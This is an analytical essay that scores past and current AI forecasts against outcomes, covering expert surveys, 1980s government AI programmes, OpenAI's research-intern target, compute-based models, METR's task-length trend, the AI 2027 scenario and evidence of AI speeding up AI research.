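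Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, have risen quickly. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best score was 8 per cent, and they thought it plausible that models would exceed 50 per cent by the end of that year. In July 2025 xAI reported 50.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 that used tools, though only on the questions without images. "Plausible" is too vague a forecast to score, but anyone who dismissed it would have been badly wrong. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, which also used tools, so some of the increase from 8 per cent comes from allowing them.

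### Robots, adoption and public opinion

The clearest exceptions to the pattern of early arrival are physical tasks. Laundry came later than forecast, and in 2022 and 2023 AI researchers gave later dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and shop salespeople than they had in 2016. Of the four jobs in the survey, only AI researcher was given an earlier date. The 2016 respondents expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers by 2027 and salespeople by 2031, so neither date has passed.

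*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* mentions two other forecasts about physical work that are still unresolved. Forecasters on Metaculus expected a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032, and an earlier group of experts expected that by about 2030 machines would be able to take over 47 per cent of the time people spend washing dishes.

Adoption is harder to summarise, because people can use AI at work without spending much on it, or spend a lot and use it little. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected that by 2030 generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of US working hours, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024, and driverless cars would provide 20 per cent of ride-hailing trips. It is too early to score either forecast. Revenue is the best measure with a result so far, and it grew much faster than forecast. Epoch AI calculates that it rose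 about 4.8-fold in 2025, while many of the forecasters who explained their reasoning had assumed it would double or triple.

The forecasters in that survey overestimated how much Americans would worry about technology. Some of the highest estimates came from forecasters who expected many people to lose their jobs to AI within the year. They could have been right about what a model can do and still have misjudged how soon the public would notice its effects.

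### Every task or every occupation?

In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but would not be able to take over every occupation until 2116. This gap of 69 years compares with 104 in the 2022 survey and 75 in 2016. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, and the occupation date should be no later than the task date. Slow adoption does not explain the gap, because Grace and colleagues asked only when automation would be feasible.

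People received one of the two versions at random, so the wording, or what came before it, probably caused most of the difference. Those asked about all occupations first had to estimate when the four jobs would be automated and name another that they thought would be among the last. Those asked about every task didn't have to do this, but they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which could have made their dates somewhat earlier.

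The list of jobs may have worked much like asking people to break a project into its parts. That directs attention to the hardest parts, and a goal that needs every part is reached only when the last one is done. Someone asked about "every task" may picture a typical task and forget the most difficult one. If so, the later date would be more careful. But listing parts also lengthens estimates that were already long enough, and nobody yet knows whether that happened here. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap.

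Some of the answers suggest that the experts did not reach their overall forecasts by combining forecasts for the parts. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to be able to do all tasks within 30 years, but gave 109 years for automating the job of AI researcher. Respondents who had studied in North America gave 74 and 124 years. These answers are inconsistent, because one job cannot take longer to automate than all tasks together. Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for all tasks moved 14 years earlier, while the dates for 15 of the 18 individual tasks that Grace and colleagues compared moved later.

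Even the form of the question affects the forecast. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had to name the year for a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away. The answers of those who instead gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. The survey also asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own field had come during their careers. Extending that rate of progress gave 19 years.

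### Human-level AI is still unscored

The 2016 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2025. It had not clearly arrived by then, but they had thought this far more likely than not, so the outcome is very little evidence about their skill. Their main forecast, an even chance of arrival by 2061, may not be testable for decades.

Later groups' forecasts differ widely, and they don't all cover the same thing. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made forecasts about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that could outperform nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that it existed and, if they did, a 50 per cent chance that they would agree by 2050. Together, those answers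 imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The panel's date is later than the one the 2023 researchers gave for every task, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work and the researchers' included it. Leaders of the main AI companies have named dates between 2026 and 2029.

Forecast dates have generally moved closer. Grace and colleagues report that the median on Metaculus fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), it is an open question whether such changes reflect evidence or an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 researchers' date and the panel's date fit that habit, since each was 24 years away when given, but the 2025 Metaculus date was only six years away.

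The AI Futures Project notes that forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about right on benchmarks for 2025. People who expected it later did just as well, so accuracy on benchmarks does not settle which group is right about the arrival date. According to Epoch AI, Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, expects a wait of several decades because he thinks benchmark scores reveal less about progress towards human-level AI, not because he thinks they will rise slowly. Benchmark problems tend to be self-contained and give quick feedback, whereas real research may involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

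The first scores will depend partly on opinion. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and specialists 9 per cent. The continuing panel relies on the majority judgement of its own members, which has already caused confusion. In 2025 the institute asked experts how panellists would judge progress in 2030, and reported the average answer as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But if every expert was sure that progress would be moderate and expected a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid, the average would be 25 per cent, even though none of them thought rapid progress likely. The institute revised its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics objected.

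## AI forecasts built from milestones

Most of the researchers in those surveys gave a date without saying how AI would get there. Other forecasters choose a measurable step, such as a vehicle that can follow a road or a program that can do a month of an engineer's work, and estimate when AI will reach it. Two governments published plans of this kind in the 1980s, and all the dates in those plans have passed. Current forecasts of this kind use more mathematics, but only their early predictions can be scored so far.

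### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

In October 1983 DARPA, the US defence research agency, published *Strategic Computing*, a ten-year plan for machine intelligence. The planners chose three military uses: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a planning system for the Navy. They worked back from each to the technology it needed. They estimated that the vehicle's program would need about 6,500 hand-written rules and would have to apply about 7,000 rules a second. Existing programs could apply at most 100 a second. DARPA spent about $1 billion over the decade, so cancelled funding explains much less of the outcome here than it does for fusion.

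| Milestone | Due | Outcome | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle follows an empty road | 1985 | 1985, for about 1 km at roughly 3 km/h | 0 |
| Vehicle finds its way across open country | about 1989 | 2005 at the earliest | at least +16 years |
| Program recognises sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary | 1988 | 1988 | 0 |
| The same with 10,000 words, any speaker and some noise | 1992 | 1993 to the late 1990s, depending on the accuracy required | +1 to about +6 years |

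DARPA ended the vehicle project at the end of the 1980s. In 2005 five vehicles finished its 212 km desert race, but the organisers had given them the route as a list of satellite coordinates, so even counting 2005 as the arrival date is generous. The planners had calculated the requirements for a system with thousands of hand-written rules, but the winning vehicle, from Stanford University, relied on machine learning and probability instead.

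Speech recognition went better because researchers already had a working method, which was to train statistical models on recordings. The models improved as recordings and computing power became more plentiful. In the second half of the 1980s, the Navy's Pacific Fleet also received a working planning aid that suggested replacements when a ship dropped out of service. The pilot's assistant ran in a simulator but never flew during the programme. Roland and Shiman (2002) stress in their history *Strategic Computing* that the separate technologies never came together into the intelligent machines the planners had described.

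Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost the government about 54 billion yen. Its leaders wanted computers that could reason from large stores of knowledge, hold conversations and translate between languages. They also set a target of 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second. The project's engineers built parallel machines that reached roughly the bottom of that range, but the computers did not converse or translate as the leaders had hoped. The inference rate was a good measure of the hardware, but it was a poor guide to how close anyone was to a machine that understood Japanese.

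### OpenAI's dated targets

In October 2025, OpenAI set dates for two research milestones. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman calling it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman described these goals as the core of OpenAI's research programme, so the dates were at least partly targets.

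On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal, an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) also attributed the result to the company's own metrics. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and reported the result.

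Much of the published evidence is about how heavily researchers use AI. By mid-August, OpenAI's coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour in the research organisation, but much of that work could have been wasted. Success rates are more informative, and they generally rose between January and July. However, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports November figures in which agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

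OpenAI's claim that its AI intern has arrived is reasonable under its own definition, since an intern may need frequent help. The forecast, made 11 months ahead, then had no timing error, but only by the company's own account. Someone who expected an intern to finish a three-day task alone would say it had not arrived.

The second target will be harder to score because OpenAI has not named a test for it. OpenAI describes an automated researcher that can advance deep learning and AI safety research under human supervision. For a March 2028 target, the usual window allows an error of almost nine months either way, so a researcher that arrived between mid-2027 and the end of 2028 would count as a hit.

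### Estimating a date from computing power

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known model based on computing power in her 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra assumed that developers could train such a system once they could afford enough computation, and estimated the date in four steps:

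- She estimated how many operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. Her comparisons with biology ranged from about 10²⁴ operations, for one human brain growing up, to about 10⁴¹, for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She gave the most weight to estimates in between, based on training a neural network about as capable as a brain.
- She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years.
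- She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years.
- She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years, up to a limit of about 1 per cent of US economic output.

The predicted date is the first year in which spending, multiplied by operations per dollar and by the gain from better algorithms, reaches the original requirement. Because the requirement was so uncertain, Cotra gave a probability for each year, with a median around 2050.

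A simplified example shows how the assumed rate of algorithmic progress changes the forecast date. Suppose transformative AI needs a billion times the computation of the largest training run of 2020, which is 30 doublings. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms each add about 0.4 doublings a year in Cotra's model, and increased spending adds 0.5. At 1.3 doublings a year, the 30 doublings take 23 years, so the date is 2043. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better algorithms had been halving the computation needed about every eight months. That is 1.5 doublings a year instead of 0.4, which brings the date forward to about 2033.

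The forecast can't be judged yet, but at least one of its inputs assumed slower progress than occurred. By 2022, Cotra had already moved her median to about 2040. The model's structure let anyone see which assumption had failed and recalculate.

An older forecast shows that computers can reach the predicted speed without gaining the predicted abilities. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human-equivalent computer would need about 10 trillion operations a second, and expected a supercomputer to match a human mind by 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed by 2002, but none could do what a person can. Cotra tried to allow for this by estimating the computation needed to train a system as well as to run it. Her model still assumes that somebody will know how to produce the right abilities once there is enough computation.

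### Extending the trend in task length

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people first attempt most of them, and METR averages the times of their successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve of the agent's success against the time a person needs. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which it is expected to succeed in 50 or 80 per cent of attempts.

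If a model has a task length of two hours, that is the time the task would take a person new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. The model is usually several times faster, and an employee who already knew the code might also need much less time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take people about 110 minutes. It found that the length of task leading models could complete at that success rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The pace then seemed to increase. ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

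To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster chooses the task length that would represent the capability being forecast. The wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, which is log₂(required length ÷ current length). The table uses an illustrative case in which task length grows from one hour to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, which takes 7.4 doublings.

| Assumed pace | Wait for 167 hours | Extra wait if the requirement is ten times longer |
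|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 52 months | 23 months |
| Doubling every 4 months | 30 months | 13 months |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less | 22 months | 5 months |

The bottom row is a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Taken literally, it reaches tasks of any length within 40 months, because the doubling times add up to a finite total. The task length a forecaster requires therefore has little effect on the forecast date, whereas it has a large effect if doubling times are constant.

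One hour was roughly the level of the best models in early 2025, so the example isn't a current forecast. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50 per cent success. If that figure doubles every four months, models would reach 167 hours in May 2027. If it doubles every seven months, they would reach it in spring 2028. For 80 per cent success, the best measured figure was 3.1 hours in May 2026, which gives April 2028 with four-month doublings and September 2029 with seven-month ones. The choice of success rate therefore moves the date by about a year or more.

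The trend has done fairly well on short forecasts. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, doubling every seven months would give about 4.9 hours by February 2026, and doubling every four months would give about 10.4. The 12-hour estimate is closer to the faster trend, but its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the slower trend's forecast fell just below the interval.

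This uncertainty is growing because METR has run short of hard tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new evaluation in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

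The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time a human needs. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easy stretch in about 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from the uneven scale. The fast growth after 30 minutes is harder to explain this way. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further, arguing that no existing scale measures AI ability well enough to show whether it is improving at a constant or an accelerating rate.

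### AI 2027 and its updates

A more ambitious forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), combines the task-length trend with the effect of AI on AI research. It describes month by month how AI companies might automate coding early in 2027, then research, and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. In the scenario, AI that codes well speeds up research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. If nothing dramatic happens in 2027, the scenario will be wrong, but their full forecast may not be.

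The authors now use a more formal AI Futures Model, which works roughly as follows:

- They define an "automated coder" as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- They choose the task length that an automated coder would need, and use METR's trend to estimate how much "effective compute" that requires. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms.
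- They project effective compute forward, allowing for the growth of computing power and research staff, and for AI's own contribution to research.
- They continue the projection to later milestones, such as a "superhuman AI researcher", at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers and no AI.

The dates have moved in both directions. Around the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was late 2029, later than in the scenario. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the required task length, at 80 per cent success, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

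The formula for task length shows how much these choices matter. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, which is 9.3 doublings from 3.1 hours. Task length would reach that level in mid-2029 if each doubling takes four months, or in mid-2028 if each takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The full model is more complicated, but this simple version matches Kokotajlo's date only if the doublings speed up.

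Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge both problems in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They write that nobody knows which finite task length, if any, corresponds to an automated coder, and that people disagree strongly about whether the trend accelerates. They therefore added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers at those companies.

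Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecast forward again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they report that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their original scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, found that the quantities predicted for 2025 were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, changes that the scenario fits into 12 months take about 18. In July, after more data arrived, they raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given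 a higher score from the start, so they didn't choose the most flattering method. But they were grading their own work, and accurate predictions of benchmark scores in 2025 don't show that the scenario is right about what those scores lead to.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, transformative AI | 2020 | median around 2050 | open; progress in algorithms faster than assumed |
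| METR trend, month-long software tasks | March 2025 | within five years | open; recent growth faster than the long-run trend |
| AI 2027 scenario, coding to superintelligence | April 2025 | during 2027 | open; measured quantities at about 75% of its pace |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | April 2026 | median mid-2028 | open |
| Lifland and colleagues, superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | open |

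### Do the milestones add up to the capability?

A forecaster could correctly predict the length of software tasks that AI can complete and still be wrong about automated research, if such tasks are only part of what researchers do. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

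Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, makes the best argument that long tasks won't be a separate obstacle. She points out that few jobs are truly a year long. Teams routinely divide year-long projects into pieces that take a few weeks, whereas it is almost impossible to divide the debugging of one failed test among several people. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them could manage a large project by splitting it up and handing out the parts. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough might itself take two months. But she thinks it might work surprisingly well for many software projects.

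The evidence from research is less favourable. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It works less well for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

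Companies' internal data also show large differences between kinds of work. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. In September OpenAI reported that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. If automated research needs all these skills, the weakest will determine when it arrives.

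Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's tasks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He converts scores on a general index of AI capability into METR's units and gets a task length of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success for the best models on 1 September. He calculates that this is 133 times the figure for real research tasks at OpenAI and 177 times the figure at Google, which implies task lengths of about 12 and 9 minutes respectively. He finds that the gap has been growing.

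These ratios are probably too large. METR's last direct measurement was 3.1 hours in May, and reaching 26.7 hours by September would have taken three doublings in under four months, far faster than any trend METR has reported. Naam also discusses the objection that some real requests are impossible. If one request in six were impossible, no model could succeed at more than 83 per cent of them, and even a very capable model's task length at 80 per cent success would appear tiny. But even a tenth of the gap Naam calculates would matter, because closing a 13-fold gap takes 3.7 doublings, or 15 months at four months each.

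### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The forecasts for 2027 depend on AI making AI research faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. METR's staff spent over 11 weeks with internal data from Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

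Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain.

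Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic publicly described the speed-up in August as "not yet by a factor of 2", although METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

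The gap between 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers is also hard to interpret. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make recent progress look faster than it was. METR's other possible explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

In September OpenAI said many of its staff had the impression that AI tools were meaningfully accelerating its research, but that it expected overall progress to speed up by less than the growth in its code and experiment counts.

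Staff opinion can't settle the matter. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them faster. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a small, loosely worded staff survey. Today's tools are far better, but that doesn't mean people have become better at judging their own speed.

A large speed-up in coding produces a smaller speed-up in research. Suppose researchers spend 60 per cent of their time writing code and running experiments, and AI makes that part ten times faster. A project of 100 days then takes 46, so research is 2.2 times as fast. Even if code and experiments took no time, research would be only 2.5 times as fast until AI also helped with the other 40 per cent. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become bottlenecks in this way, along with computing power.

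Lifland and colleagues based their November forecast largely on METR's estimate. They calculated that AI alone was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast (1 plus 80 per cent of the extra 0.9), five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The same calculation gives 1.3 with METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers. The move to 2027 therefore depends heavily on one company's data, most of which the public cannot see.

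A forecaster could also count the acceleration twice. If AI's help has already shortened the doubling time of task length to four months, dividing that by 1.7 applies part of the same speed-up again. The calculation is sound only if the doubling time comes from the earlier period that METR compared Anthropic's progress against.

### Models and experts on the same questions

Forecasters using milestone models and experts giving direct judgments have rarely answered exactly the same question. The best comparison is on the length of tasks that AI models will complete with 80 per cent success at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 3.4 hours. Extrapolating from the April level also gives 3.4 hours if task length doubles every seven months, but 6.4 hours if it doubles every four. The best model had almost reached 3.4 hours by May, so the experts seem to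 have followed the older, slower trend when the recent one was more accurate.

An expert who knew the trend well made the same mistake. In January 2026 Cotra, who had since joined METR, forecast the length of the longest tasks that AI could complete with 50 per cent success at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She allowed for recent acceleration and chose 24, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. After seeing the February estimate of 12 hours, she thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

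The models have produced earlier dates for human-level AI than the surveys have. Cotra's median was around 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022, while AI researchers surveyed in 2019 and 2022 gave 2060 for machines that could do every task. The gap is now much larger, since the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only about a 40 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050. The definitions differ, and a superhuman AI researcher could exist before AI can do most other jobs, but that can't plausibly explain a gap of more than 20 years. The two groups disagree about how far success on measurable tasks carries over to other tasks.

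The evidence so far suggests that the models deserve more trust than expert medians for forecasts, a year or two ahead, of quantities that METR and others can measure. But that evidence comes from a few forecasts during one period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who expected acceleration would have looked skilful. It provides little evidence about when research will be automated.

### Chip scaling or fusion?

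The case for comparing AI with chip scaling is strong. The length of tasks AI can complete has grown fairly regularly since 2019, much as the half-pitch of memory chips shrank for decades. Developers can continue the trend through larger training runs, better algorithms or more computation while a model works on a problem, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. They can also fund each improvement by selling the previous one, which fusion laboratories could never do.

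Chip clock speeds rose just as reliably until every way of raising them ran into the same limit on heat. AI progress could face a similar shared limit in the difficulty of checking answers. If all the main methods improve models mostly on tasks a computer can grade, the length of tasks that models can complete could keep doubling on METR's tests while their research judgment improves slowly.

AI milestones, like those in fusion, may be far from the goal. Engineers finished the Princeton tokamak about 18 months late, but it never reached breakeven, because they could schedule its construction but couldn't predict how the fuel would behave. AI developers may likewise reach 167-hour tasks on time and find that automated research needs something else. Forecasters who cut the required task length from three years to one because a new model impressed them are still guessing how far away the goal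 is. The desert vehicle of the 1980s passed its first test on schedule but passed a later one at least 16 years late.

AI seems to combine roadmap-style progress with open-ended research. Progress on well-specified coding and mathematics resembles chip scaling, and forecasts of when AI will reach a measured level of performance are worth taking seriously a year or two ahead. Getting from there to AI that does research without people is still an open-ended problem, so forecasts of that date should have a much wider range than the task-length formula gives. The range should include earlier dates as well as later ones, because AI might acquire research judgment as suddenly as it learned to prove famous theorems.

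AI can also speed up its own development more directly than chips or fusion reactors can. A better tokamak, for example, doesn't design the next one. If AI can improve the parts of research that now hold it back, progress is more likely to come earlier than expected than the record of other technologies would suggest. METR's request for new evaluations tests one of those parts directly. A rise in the number of useful designs, which was zero in November, would be better evidence for a date in 2027 than another doubling of task length.
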